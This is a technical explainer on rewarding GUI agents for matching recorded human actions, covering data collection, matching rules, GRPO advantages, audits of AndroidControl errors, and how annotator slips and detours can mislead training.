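# Flawed and idiosyncratic human demonstrations as references for step rewards

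## How does a recorded human action become a step reward?

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates websites, phone apps and desktop programs through the same graphical interface a person uses. It takes a screenshot as input and outputs a click, a scroll or typed text. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and train it further on examples of completed tasks. Many of these examples are demonstrations, which are recordings of the screens and actions as a person carries out a task. One common way to use a demonstration is to reward the agent at each step for doing what the person did.

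Rewarding a model for matching recorded human actions takes few resources and works fairly well. But people misclick, take detours, look around and have habits, and this method also rewards the model for copying all of that. How much harm this does depends on how an action is converted into a reward, so it helps to follow a single click from the annotator (the person who made the recording) to the number that the training algorithm receives.

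### From a person at a screen to pairs of screen and action

Recording tools differ a lot in how much ordinary human behavior they capture. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. At each step, the worker first clicked an element on the page, then confirmed the selection and chose an operation (click, type or select an option). The tool stored the target element and operation as a pair, along with a snapshot of the page. Confirming the selection gave workers a chance to notice a wrong click before the tool recorded it as a step.

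AndroidControl, the dataset that Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) released with *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, contains 15,283 demonstrations by 20 annotators. Each annotator controlled a real phone through a web app on a desktop computer, choosing actions from a short list (click, long press, type, scroll, home, back, open an app, wait). Annotators typed a description of each action before taking it, such as "set the hours to 6", and the app recorded a new screenshot afterward. The instructions told them to avoid unnecessary actions. People who have to describe each action before taking it presumably slip less often than people using a phone normally.

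Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, wanted to record people using computers as they normally do. Their tool runs in the background on the annotators' own computers and captures screen video, mouse signals and keystrokes. A typical task produces thousands of these raw events, so a program merges mouse movements into the click they lead to, keystrokes into a string of text, and Ctrl+C into one hotkey action. The program then pairs each action with a frame from the video. The frame at the moment of a click may reveal the correct action, because the pointer may already be on the right button. The program therefore goes back to the start of the mouse movement and takes the last visibly different frame before it. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps. Wang and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement that every recorded step be correct,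 because they considered errors useful as long as they can be identified.

Large-scale recording of people continues. Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *WebChain*, released 31,725 human trajectories on real websites, about 318,000 steps in all. (A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, by a person or an agent.)

Recording tools all produce data in much the same format. Each step becomes one training example containing the task instruction, the actions so far, the current screen and the action the person took. Training compares the agent's action with the person's, which is called the reference action.

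In a made-up example used throughout, an annotator has to change the delivery address on an order at an online shop. The annotator takes eight steps, although the direct path has four: open Account, open Orders, open the order, and select Edit address.

| Step | Screen | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | Click Account |
| 2 | Account menu | Click Wish list |
| 3 | Wish list | Go back |
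| 4 | Account menu | Click Orders |
| 5 | List of orders | Open the order |
| 6 | Order page, top | Scroll down |
| 7 | Order page, bottom | Scroll up |
| 8 | Order page, top | Click Edit address |

Step 2 is a slip, an action the annotator did not intend. Wish list is directly above Orders in the menu, and the annotator clicked one line too high. Step 3 corrects the slip. At step 6 the annotator overlooks the Edit address button and scrolls to find it. This scroll is an exploratory action, which helps locate something but does not itself carry out the task. The recording ends with the right address on the right order. It also contains the same account menu twice, with Wish list as the reference action the first time and Orders the second.

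### The matching rule

A matching reward is high when the agent's action agrees with the reference action and low otherwise. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a training recipe for web and phone agents, give a rule that is typical and fully specified:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (type × text × place)

Each of the four terms is either 0 or 1.

- Format is 1 if a program can parse the agent's answer.
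- Type is 1 if the agent chose the same kind of action as the annotator, for example a click.
- Text is 1 if the words the agent typed overlap enough with the words the annotator typed. The measure is word-level F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the agent's words that appear in the recorded text, and the share of the recorded words that appear in the agent's text. The F1 has to exceed 0.5.
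- Place is 1 if the agent's click falls inside the box around the element that the annotator clicked. Many datasets store only a point, so Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model draw the boxes.

Because the last three terms multiply, failing any one of them reduces the credit for the action to zero. A full match scores 1.0, and a well-formed action that doesn't match scores 0.1. The text test is fairly loose. Suppose the annotator typed "14 Elm Street Flat 2" and the agent types "14 Elm Street". All three of the agent's words are among the five recorded words, so the F1 is 0.75 and the text passes, although a parcel may not arrive without the flat number.

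The score depends only on the agent's answer and the reference, not on whether the action helps to change the address. A click on Orders scores 1.0 at step 4. At step 2, on the same menu, it scores 0.1, and a click on Wish list scores 1.0.

Other systems calculate the reward differently. Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, add the parts instead of multiplying them, giving one point for the right action type, one for a click inside the box, and a further reward for format. A click in the wrong place therefore still earns the point for action type. *MobileForge* (2026) uses a weighted version in which a click outside the box earns less the farther it lands from the center, and typed text earns its F1 score. Its training needs no human annotation, so it illustrates only the form of the rule, not the use of human references. The MAI-UI Team at Alibaba, in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical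 Report* (2026), also gives separate credit for the action type and the quality of its arguments, and subtracts penalties for repetition and incorrect sensitive actions. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), an answer that disagrees with the reference scores −0.5, an unparseable answer scores −1.0, and an answer that passes every check, including two by a language model acting as judge, scores 1.0.

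The Alibaba and Xiaomi systems take many of their training steps from agents' own runs, so their references are only partly human. Both follow action matching with a stage that rewards finishing the whole task in a live environment. *UI-Mate* (2026) skips action matching and goes straight from fine-tuning to rewards for task completion.

Scoring an agent's actions against a recording is appealing because training never has to execute them. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single step in a live interface can take half a second to two seconds, and a wrong one may delete a file or buy something. With a recording, the rule scores the action and the example ends there, so an agent that clicks Orders at step 2 never sees the list of orders.

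### From a score to a change in the model

The older way to use a demonstration is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded answer y more probable in the recorded state x. It does this by minimizing −log π(y | x), where the policy π is the probability the model gives to each possible answer in each state. The model makes no attempt of its own. It is trained to reproduce the recorded answer exactly, including the digits of the click coordinates and any written reasoning that comes with the answer.

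With a matching reward the model has to act first. The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For one recorded state it samples a group of answers from the current policy (eight of them in GUI-Libra) and scores each with the matching rule. It then turns every score into an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward of one sampled answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Implementations often add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The method limits how far a single update can move any probability, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

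In step 4 of the example, the reference action is a click on Orders. If two of the eight samples click Orders and the other six click elsewhere, the rewards are two 1.0s and six 0.1s, so μ is 0.325 and σ is about 0.39. Each match gets an advantage of +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58. After the update, the model is more likely to click Orders on that screen.

When a group contains only two reward levels, the advantages depend only on the share p of samples that match. A match gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a miss gets −√(p/(1 − p)), whether the levels are 1.0 and 0.1 or 1.0 and −0.5. The rarer outcome therefore has the larger advantage in absolute value. If one sample in eight matches, its advantage is +2.65. If seven match, each has an advantage of +0.38 and the one miss has −2.65.

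For the same reason, partial credit for the action type often has little effect. If all eight samples are clicks, all eight earn the credit, and subtracting the average removes it. The credit makes a difference only when some samples are clicks and others are another type, such as scrolls.

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that state. The training run in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* discards such groups. GRPO can therefore reinforce a reference action only if the model already produces it sometimes. This is the main practical difference from supervised fine-tuning, which pushes the model toward the recorded action even if the model gives it a very low probability.

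### The same labels inside a learned scorer

A match can also serve as a label for training a second model, often called a process reward model, that can score actions in states nobody recorded. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained one on human steps and on actions that models proposed for the same tasks. The human steps got a reward of 1, because each was "assumed to be correct by default". The body of the paper describes the labels for the proposed actions as measuring effectiveness and not merely similarity to people, but the labeling rule in the appendix compares each action with the recording. On the phone tasks, a click counts as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded point, or if both points fall in the same element's box after the box is enlarged to 240% of its size.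 On a phone, 14% of the screen may well span two neighboring menu rows, in which case a click on Wish list would count as correct when the recorded click was on Orders.

The scorer learns to predict these labels by minimizing the squared error. Once it is trained, the agent proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score. On 120 live phone tasks that human judges assessed, GPT-4o completed 58.1% with the scorer and 40.3% without it. The match labels are therefore useful, even though the annotators' mistakes are also labeled 1.

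### Why a match is supposed to be trustworthy

Yang and colleagues spell out an assumption that most work of this kind leaves implicit. For each state s, let A*(s) be the set of valid actions, those that correctly advance the task, and let ã(s) be the one action in the recording. In simplified form the matching reward is 1 if the agent's action a equals ã(s), and 0 otherwise. They call this reward partially verifiable if two things hold:

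- a reward of 1 implies that a is in A*(s);
- a reward of 0 does not imply that a is outside A*(s).

The second condition describes a familiar problem, the false negative, in which a valid action gets no reward. At step 4, for example, an agent might reach the order by typing its number into the shop's search box. If that works, the action is valid but still scores as a miss. *LiteGUI* (2026) addresses this by comparing the agent's action with several acceptable answers and keeping the best score. GUI-Libra adjusts the advantages to reduce the penalty for a miss without changing the credit for a match.

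The first condition justifies trusting a match only under the setup's premise that ã(s) always belongs to A*(s). If the recorded action is valid and the agent's action is the same, then the agent's action is valid too. Nothing in the recording guarantees the premise. The same paper reports errors in roughly 20% of AndroidControl's action types and coordinates, and Yang and colleagues filter their training data, so they plainly do not assume the premise holds for all raw recordings.

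The premise is false at step 2 of the example. Clicking Wish list does not help change the address, but an agent that clicks it receives the full reward. This is a false positive, a reward for an action that is not valid. The remaining questions are how often the premise fails, what the agent learns when it does, and whether anyone can catch the bad steps before they become labels.

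## What is wrong with recorded human actions, and how often?

Two groups have audited AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded human actions, and each found fault with about a fifth of what it examined. Researchers often assume that such recordings are correct. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists AndroidControl among the datasets that contain only perfect trajectories, and *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls its 709 phone demonstrations "optimal ground-truth trajectories".

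The two groups counted different things. One looked for actions that disagree with the annotator's own description of the step, while the other looked for anything that could make a capable agent fail, including badly worded instructions. Only some of these faults are human errors, so it helps to sort them by cause before comparing the numbers.

### Six causes

| Cause | Example in the address task | Where it comes from | Is the recorded action valid? |
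|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Clicking Wish list instead of Orders | Annotator | No |
| Detour | Going through the help pages to find the orders | Annotator | Often not |
| Exploratory action | Scrolling to look for a button | Annotator | Only if the button is out of view |
| Habit | Always using the menu, never the search box | Annotator | Yes |
| Misread or vague instruction | Changing the billing address | Annotator, or whoever wrote the instruction | Yes, but for another task |
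| Recording fault | Saving the screenshot after the page has changed | Software | Yes, but stored with the wrong screen |

The causes overlap. In the address example, the slip at step 2 and the return at step 3 together form a detour. Step 3 is fine on its own, because an agent on the wish list should go back. A wasteful stretch of a recording can therefore contain good reference actions.

Exploratory actions are hard to judge because the judgment depends heavily on what the annotator knew. Someone who has never used the shop is right to scroll when they can't find a button. But the Edit address button was on the screen all along, so an agent that spots it gains nothing from the scroll at step 6.

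Annotators' habits can cause trouble when they differ, even if none of them is an error. In *A3* (2025), a benchmark of phone agents, many agents started typing before they had selected a text field. One suggested reason is that some annotators click the field first, while others skip the click if the app has already selected the field. If an agent learns to skip the click even when no field is selected, the text it types is not entered.

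Instructions can also be flawed. AndroidControl's annotators both wrote the instructions and carried them out, and Li and colleagues deliberately left in typos and grammatical errors because people often make them. For the last four months of collection, they also asked annotators to impersonate 20 different personas to make the tasks more varied. None of this makes a click wrong, but a click can match what the annotator had in mind without matching what the instruction says.

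Software can also introduce flaws into a recording, even when the person did everything right. *UI-Mate* checks its recordings for screenshots that already reveal the target, screenshots of pages that had not finished loading, and contamination from the annotation tool. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) reports badly rendered screenshots in Mind2Web and steps where the box around the clicked element was empty. Mind2Web's screenshots also show more than the worker could have seen at once, because their median height is 4,200 pixels, far taller than an ordinary screen.

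Audits often lump human and software faults together. *META-GUI* (2022), a dataset of phone tasks set in conversations, had reviewers check by hand whether the recorded actions fitted the conversation, whether any action was invalid "due to the system error or misoperation", and whether any was redundant. They repaired small mistakes and threw out tasks that needed major changes. About 63.6% of the conversations passed, which left 1,125. The failure rate is high, but it doesn't separate people's slips, their detours, and software faults.

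### Checking AndroidControl against the annotators' own words

GUI-Libra's figure of roughly 20% comes from a check of 500 steps. Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, compare each recorded action with the written instruction for that step. They kept the 398 steps where the two agreed and dropped the other 102, or 20.4%. With a sample this small, the figure could be off by three or four percentage points by chance.

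Comparing each action with its description is a good way to find slips, because AndroidControl's annotators had to describe each action before taking it. At step 2 of the address example, the annotator would have typed something like "open my orders" and then clicked Wish list, and the mismatch shows the slip. The comparison also catches recording faults that put a click in the wrong place.

It does not catch detours or exploratory actions, because the annotator meant to take them. "Scroll down" followed by a scroll down is a perfect match even if the scroll was unnecessary. The rate of all poor reference actions could therefore be above 20%. The model also makes mistakes, and some of the 102 rejected steps may have been fine, so the true rate of slips and recording faults could be below 20%.

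AndroidControl's demonstrations average 5.5 steps. With one step in five faulty, only about 30% of demonstrations would be free of faults if the faults fell at random (0.8 to the power of 5.5 is 0.29). Faults probably cluster in certain apps and with certain annotators, which would leave more demonstrations clean.

### Starting from what agents get wrong

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025, *AndroidControl-Curated*) noticed that training on more of AndroidControl sometimes made an agent less accurate, and they suspected the data was the cause.

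Leung and colleagues first loosened the scoring rule for clicks, so that a click anywhere inside the right element counts. Then they collected the items that three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) had all failed. They reasoned that when three strong and different agents all fail an item, a broken item is a more likely explanation than three incapable agents. A language model reviewed each of these items along with the agents' failed attempts, named a cause, and proposed a new instruction or a new reference action. Human experts then checked a large random sample of these proposals. Leung and colleagues call the items tasks, but the examples they show are single steps.

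They sort the faults into three categories and give an example of each:

- Unclear task. In the art app DeviantArt, the instruction is to get inspiration from literature artwork by a particular artist. It gives no hint of where to find this, and the reference action is simply a click on the search section. The corrected instruction sends the agent to the app's Daily Deviations section.
- Multiple valid actions. In a cooking app, the instruction is to look for a venison goulash recipe. The reference action is typing the text, but clicking the search bar first is just as good. The corrected item accepts both.
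- Wrong ground truth, meaning a wrong reference action. In the art app Artsy, the task is to find literature art and the search results are already on the screen. The reference action is a swipe to the left. The correction replaces it with a click on one of the results.

Only the last category is directly about poor recorded actions. An unclear task is a fault of the instruction. The goulash item is a false negative, because typing was fine and the scoring rule should have accepted the click too. The same difference in habit appeared in *A3*. Even the left swipe, which Leung and colleagues call nonsensical, may have been an exploratory action by an annotator flicking through the results to see what was there.

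### 20%, 30% or 70%?

Leung and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much of AndroidControl is flawed. In their introduction, they put it at approximately 30%. Their diagram marks about 30% of the benchmark as suspect and about 70% of those suspect items as faulty, which is about 20% of the whole. Later they write that the three categories of flaw affect over 70% of the samples.

The diagram is almost certainly right. An item could enter the pool only if all three agents failed it. Under the looser click rule, Qwen3-VL-235B passed 71.7% of the benchmark's harder version, so the pool could contain at most 28.3% of that version. Faults found only in the pool therefore can't affect 70% of all items. The category shares add up to 69.88%, which makes sense as a share of the pool. The 30% in the introduction would then be the size of the pool before the reviewer cleared some of its items.

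Read this way, the shares convert as follows:

| Category | Share as printed | Share of the whole benchmark, if the pool is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 24.13% | 7.2% |
| Multiple valid actions | 8.12% | 2.4% |
| Wrong reference action | 37.63% | 11.3% |
| Total | 69.88% | 21.0% |

Both audits report about 20%, but the match is largely a coincidence. Leung and colleagues found that the reference action is wrong in about 11% of items, roughly half the rate Yang and colleagues found.

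### How much did the corrections change the scores?

After curation, the best agents pass about 75% of the harder items, up from about 60%. About two thirds of that gain comes from a looser rule for clicks, which changes no recorded action, so bad human labels can explain at most the remaining third. The original rule requires the agent's click to land on or very near the exact recorded point, so an agent could press the right button and still fail.

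Leung and colleagues scored five agents after each stage:

| Agent | Original (%) | Looser click rule (%) | Corrected items (%) | Gain from click rule (points) | Gain from corrections (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
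| Magma-R1 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 11.5 | 6.2 |

The looser click rule adds 6.9 to 11.5 points, and the corrected instructions and labels add 3.1 to 6.2. This split is imperfect because something else in the scoring probably changed at the first stage too. Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy on the type of action alone rose from 67.3% to 82.9% at that stage, and a rule about where a click may land should not affect whether the agent chose to click.

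The gains from corrections are also smaller than one would expect. The harder items were selected because Qwen3-VL-235B had failed them. Suppose 21% of them were faulty. If faulty labels were the main reason it failed those items, correcting the labels should have let it pass most of them. Instead it gained 4.8 points, less than a quarter of 21. Either many of these items are hard even with good labels, or many of the corrections didn't fix the problem. Leung and colleagues conclude that the quality of the benchmark, not the agents, was the primary bottleneck, but their numbers support this much better for the click rule than for the human errors.

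### Flaws that an audit of failures can't see

Correcting only the items that certain agents failed biases those agents' scores upward, because a correction can turn a failure into a pass but not the reverse. An auditor who corrected a random sample would sometimes turn a pass into a failure, where an agent had matched a wrong reference action. Magma-R1 was not one of the three screening agents, so it could have lost points. But Leung and colleagues trained it on 2,400 samples from their curated data, so its gain is not a neutral check either.

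A more serious problem for step rewards is that the procedure misses the flaws that agents have learned to copy. InfiGUI-R1 trained on more than 31,000 original AndroidControl items. If it learned to make the same needless swipes as the annotators, it passes the item by matching the faulty reference, which keeps the item out of the pool. In the address example, if even one of the three agents clicks Wish list at step 2, the procedure treats that mistaken click as a correct label.

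The 11% therefore probably undercounts wrong reference actions. The main reason to doubt this is that the language model reviewing the items was told that three agents had failed each one, which may have led it to mark labels as wrong too often.

### Other recordings

Android in the Wild, an older dataset with some 715,000 recorded steps, has similar problems. For *AMEX* (2024), a later dataset for phone agents, researchers trained an agent called SphAgent and hired reviewers to re-examine two parts of the Android in the Wild test set. The reviewers removed repeated and redundant screenshots, then judged both the agent's action and the recorded human action on each remaining screen. Overall, they rated the agent's actions better than the human ones. On some screens both actions were correct but touched different elements, so a reward for matching the recording would have penalized the agent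 for a correct action.

Berkovitch and colleagues checked samples of more than 100 demonstrations each from Mind2Web and from Android in the Zoo, a subset of Android in the Wild that its creators had already filtered for errors. They still rejected 17% of the Android sample, against about 5% of the web sample. Recordings that did not carry out the instruction were more common on Android. The web rejections also included the bad screenshots and empty boxes mentioned above. These rates count whole demonstrations, so they aren't comparable with the 20% of steps in AndroidControl. Berkovitch and colleagues would have kept a demonstration that reached its goal even if it contained a slip and two detours.

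Mind2Web is cleaner, which may be because its workers had to confirm each element before the recording tool stored it. The different kinds of tasks may also contribute.

One would expect the most slips in AgentNet, because its annotators used their own computers normally and its creators chose to keep the errors. Hu and colleagues labeled the errors in a sample of 100 AgentNet trajectories. They estimated that 84.3% were execution errors, meaning that the annotator chose the wrong control, aimed at the right one and missed, or typed the wrong thing. They attribute this to the annotator knowing the goal. Someone who knows the goal rarely intends a wrong action but can still misclick or mistype.

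Agents fail differently from people. Hu and colleagues labeled 619 failed attempts by six agents and found that only 19.1% of the root causes were execution errors. Planning and perception errors, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year or counting ten list items as nine, made up 57.3%. In the remaining 23.5%, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

The 84.3% is a share of errors, not of steps, so it doesn't measure how often AgentNet's annotators slip. It may also be too high. A model wrote AgentNet's built-in error notes by comparing only the screenshots just before and after each action. This comparison can reveal a misclick but may miss a wrong date in a form, which may not matter until ten steps later. If the labelers relied on these notes, they would have found mostly slips.

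### How directly do people navigate?

Neither audit of AndroidControl counted detours separately, so the best measurements come from studies of how people navigate the web. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, analyzed more than 30,000 rounds of a game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. Typically, the shortest route was about three clicks and players needed one or two more. Most first went to a broad article with many links, such as one about a country, and then moved toward the target through related topics.

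West and Leskovec call this mostly very efficient, and it is for players who can't see where the links lead, because going through a well-connected page is a sensible way to search. To someone who can see the whole network, the same clicks look like a detour. An annotator in an unfamiliar app is in much the same position as these players. The extra steps are reasonable for the annotator, but an agent that has seen the app many times doesn't need them.

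People also often go back to earlier pages. Tauscher and Greenberg (1997), in *How People Revisit Web Pages*, logged 23 people's browsing for about six weeks. About 58% of page visits were to pages the person had already seen, and the Back button accounted for about 30% of navigation actions. Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008) ran a similar study in *Not Quite the Average* and found that the Back button's share had fallen to about 14%, partly because people had started opening pages in new windows and tabs.

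Most of this backtracking is not a mistake. Someone comparing three hotels has to return to the list twice. Annotators have a set goal, and those for AndroidControl were told to avoid unnecessary actions, so their recordings should be more direct than everyday browsing. People using their own devices may be harder to learn from because, as Berkovitch and colleagues point out, they switch between tasks, change their minds partway through, and are sometimes not very good with computers.

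## What does a matching reward teach when the recorded action is a poor one?

A matching reward is unreliable at the steps where the annotator went wrong, because it comes from the same recording. At step 2 of the address example, an agent can earn the reward only by copying the misclick on Wish list. This matters because researchers often present reinforcement learning as a way to outdo the people in the recordings. In their survey of reinforcement learning for GUI agents, Hu and colleagues write that it can improve on noisy, redundant or suboptimal demonstrations, provided the rewards are reliable.

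### One slip and eight samples

Suppose the policy already handles this menu fairly well. Of eight sampled answers, six click Orders and two click Wish list. A plain matching reward gives 1 to the two copies of the slip and 0 to the six correct clicks. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantages are:

- Wish list: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- Orders: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

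These are the same numbers as at step 4, with the two buttons swapped. In this group, the wrong answers have above-average rewards, so after the update the model is more likely to click Wish list on a screen where it was mostly right before.

The update also affects the written reasoning that comes before the action in each GUI-Libra answer, because GRPO raises the probability of every word in an above-average answer. One of the two samples may wrongly state that past orders are on the wish list. The other may correctly identify Orders as the target but click one row too high. Both get +1.73, so the second sample trains the model to click an item other than the one named in its reasoning.

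### When no sample copies the slip

If none of the eight samples clicks Wish list, exact matching gives them all zero reward, and the model learns nothing from the step. The slip wastes some computing time but does no other harm.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. Formally, an inactive label has a probability of exactly zero. Language models hardly ever give any action zero probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. The important quantity is the chance that at least one sample in the group reproduces the recorded mistake.

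Supervised fine-tuning has no such filter, because it always trains on the recorded answer. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote its update as reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward that weights each match by 1/π(y | x), the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) derive the same weight in *GFT*. A slip with a probability of 25% gets a weight of 4, and one with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100. The weight exactly offsets how rarely the model would have sampled the slip on its own.

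In a toy version of step 2, the policy has one adjustable score per menu item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of Wish list by 1 − p, where p is the item's current probability. GRPO raises it by the summed advantages of the copies divided by eight, which is 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.43 in the group above. The table averages the GRPO change over all the groups the policy might sample, and leaves out the learning rate.

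| Probability of the slip | Chance of at least one copy in eight samples | Average push from GRPO | Push from supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The sizes in the last two columns aren't directly comparable, because developers set a different learning rate for each method. For GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for GRPO than for supervised fine-tuning. But the trends are opposite. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model most toward slips to which it assigns low probability, while GRPO barely moves it toward them.

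Wu and colleagues remove the weight by multiplying the loss by the model's probability for the recorded answer. In the toy version, this cuts the push toward a slip that the model gives a 1% probability from 0.99 to about 0.01. It would slow the learning of good but unfamiliar actions just as much, since the model gives those a low probability too.

Many developers use both methods in sequence. Yang and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on 81,000 steps and then run GRPO on about half of them. This order can reinforce a slip that gets through their filters. A model that almost never clicked Wish list may start to do so after fine-tuning on step 2, and GRPO would then reward those clicks for matching the recorded action.

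### How partial credit changes this

Exact matching is harsh, but its harshness gives some protection against bad references. Rewards with partial credit can remove it.

Credit for the right type of action makes no difference at step 2, because the slip and the correct action are both clicks. It matters at step 6, where the reference is the needless scroll down. Suppose seven samples click Edit address and one scrolls up, which is useless at the top of a page. Under exact matching, all eight miss the reference, so each gets zero advantage. The phone reward in *PACT* (2026), however, gives 1.0 point for the right action type before it scores the details. Under a rule like this, the useless scroll gets an advantage of +2.65, and each correct click gets −0.38.

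Rewarding closeness to the recorded click can move the model toward the wrong target even when every sample is right. *HiconAgent* (2025) gives a click 1 − d points, where d is its distance from the recorded click, on top of points for format and action type. Suppose all eight samples at step 2 click Orders. Four land near the top edge of the row, 0.03 from the recorded click on Wish list, and four land in the middle of the row, 0.05 away. The first four earn 0.97 for closeness and the others earn 0.95. This gap is small, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update moves the model's clicks up, toward the wrong row.

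Several systems limit how far this pull reaches. In *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), the reward for a click is exp(−(x⁴ + y⁴)), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the reference, measured in units of a set tolerance. A click half a tolerance away along one axis earns 0.94, one at a full tolerance earns 0.37, and one at two tolerances earns almost nothing. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) gives credit for closeness only if the action type matches, and the credit for clicks falls exponentially with distance. Either rule could still pull clicks from one menu row toward a neighboring one.

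*SCA* (2026) scores samples by how close they are to the recorded action when none in the group matches it. This is sensible if the recorded action is right, because a near miss is better than a distant one. But if the recorded action is a mistake, this rule gives it influence that it would not have had under exact matching.

Rewarding closeness to the recorded click can also favor the correct action by luck. Suppose five samples click Orders, the correct target, and three click Log out at the bottom of the menu. Orders is nearer to the recorded misclick on Wish list, so the Orders clicks get +0.77 and the Log out clicks get −1.29. A misclick usually lands near its intended target, so rewarding closeness to the misclick partly rewards closeness to the target.

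### When the signal points the wrong way

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error in the reward GRPO can bear. They divide a model's answers into good and bad ones and describe the reward by two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of good answers that earn nothing, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that earn the reward. The direction of learning depends on a single number:

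J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

J is also the chance that a good answer earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. In their model, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ. At J = 1, the reward is perfect. At J = 0.5, training still improves the answers but needs roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0, the reward doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, and below zero, bad answers come to dominate, which also happened in their coding experiments.

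Rad and colleagues assume that errors occur at random, at one rate for all good answers and another for all bad ones. Errors from a recording aren't random, because at a given step the same action earns the reward every time. J is still easy to calculate for a single state. The derivation below uses their definition but is not their result.

Let v be the total probability that the policy gives to valid actions, and q the probability that it gives to the reference action.

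- If the reference action is valid, a share q/v of the valid answers earns the reward and no invalid answer does. So J = q/v, which is never negative.
- If the reference action is invalid, no valid answer earns the reward. The false-negative rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is q/(1 − v). So J = −q/(1 − v), which is never positive.

| Step and reference action | What the policy does | J |
|---|---|---|
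| 4, Orders | Orders 75%, wrong items 25% | 1 |
| 4, Orders | Orders 30%, search box (also valid) 30%, wrong items 40% | 0.5 |
| 2, Wish list | Orders 75%, other wrong items 25%, never Wish list | 0 |
| 2, Wish list | Orders 60%, Wish list 10%, other wrong items 30% | −0.25 |
| 2, Wish list | Orders 75%, Wish list 25% | −1 |

The last row is the worked example above. J/σ is −1 / 0.433 = −2.31, which is the gap between −0.58 for Orders and +1.73 for Wish list.

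An unrecorded alternative, such as the search box, therefore weakens the signal without reversing it. The signal also partly recovers during training, because q/v rises toward 1 as the policy shifts from the search box to the recorded click. This shift is a loss if the search box was the better route, but the agent still does something valid. When the reference is wrong, training makes the signal worse, because Wish list accounts for a growing share of the wrong clicks and J moves toward −1.

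J groups all invalid actions together, which hides one complication. If the policy mostly clicks Help, which is also wrong, the update lowers the probability of Help as well as Orders, although Orders can gain for a while as Help declines. If training continued on this one state, Wish list would still eventually become the most likely action, since no other action ever earns the reward.

### Detours and long recordings

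Four of the eight steps in the address recording (2, 3, 6 and 7) are not on the direct route, but only the slip at step 2 and the needless scroll at step 6 are poor references. Going back at step 3 is still a good reference, and so is scrolling back up at step 7, since the agent is at the bottom of the page and the button is at the top. Agents will sometimes open the wrong page too, and a flawless recording has no example of how to recover.

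The matching reward does not penalize detours. Scrolling away from the button at step 6 earns as much as clicking it at step 8. An agent gets full marks for reproducing all eight steps, just as it would for reproducing a direct four-step recording. The harm appears only when the agent works on real tasks. Yang and colleagues allow 15 steps per task on the web benchmark WebArena-Lite-v2, so an agent that took twice as many steps as necessary would fail every task there with a direct route of more than seven steps.

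A detour in the recording can also teach an agent to loop. At the top of the order page, the recording has two reference actions, scrolling down at step 6 and clicking Edit address at step 8. At the bottom, it has one, scrolling up. The agent's input at steps 6 and 8 differs only in the list of earlier actions. An agent that makes little use of this list may scroll down, scroll up, and scroll down again.

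Roundabout recordings also count for more in training. If the training program draws steps evenly from a pool, an eight-step recording of a task supplies twice as many examples as a four-step recording of the same task. For GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues drop recordings with fewer than 3 or more than 50 steps, but a 50-step recording can still supply almost 17 times as many examples as a 3-step one.

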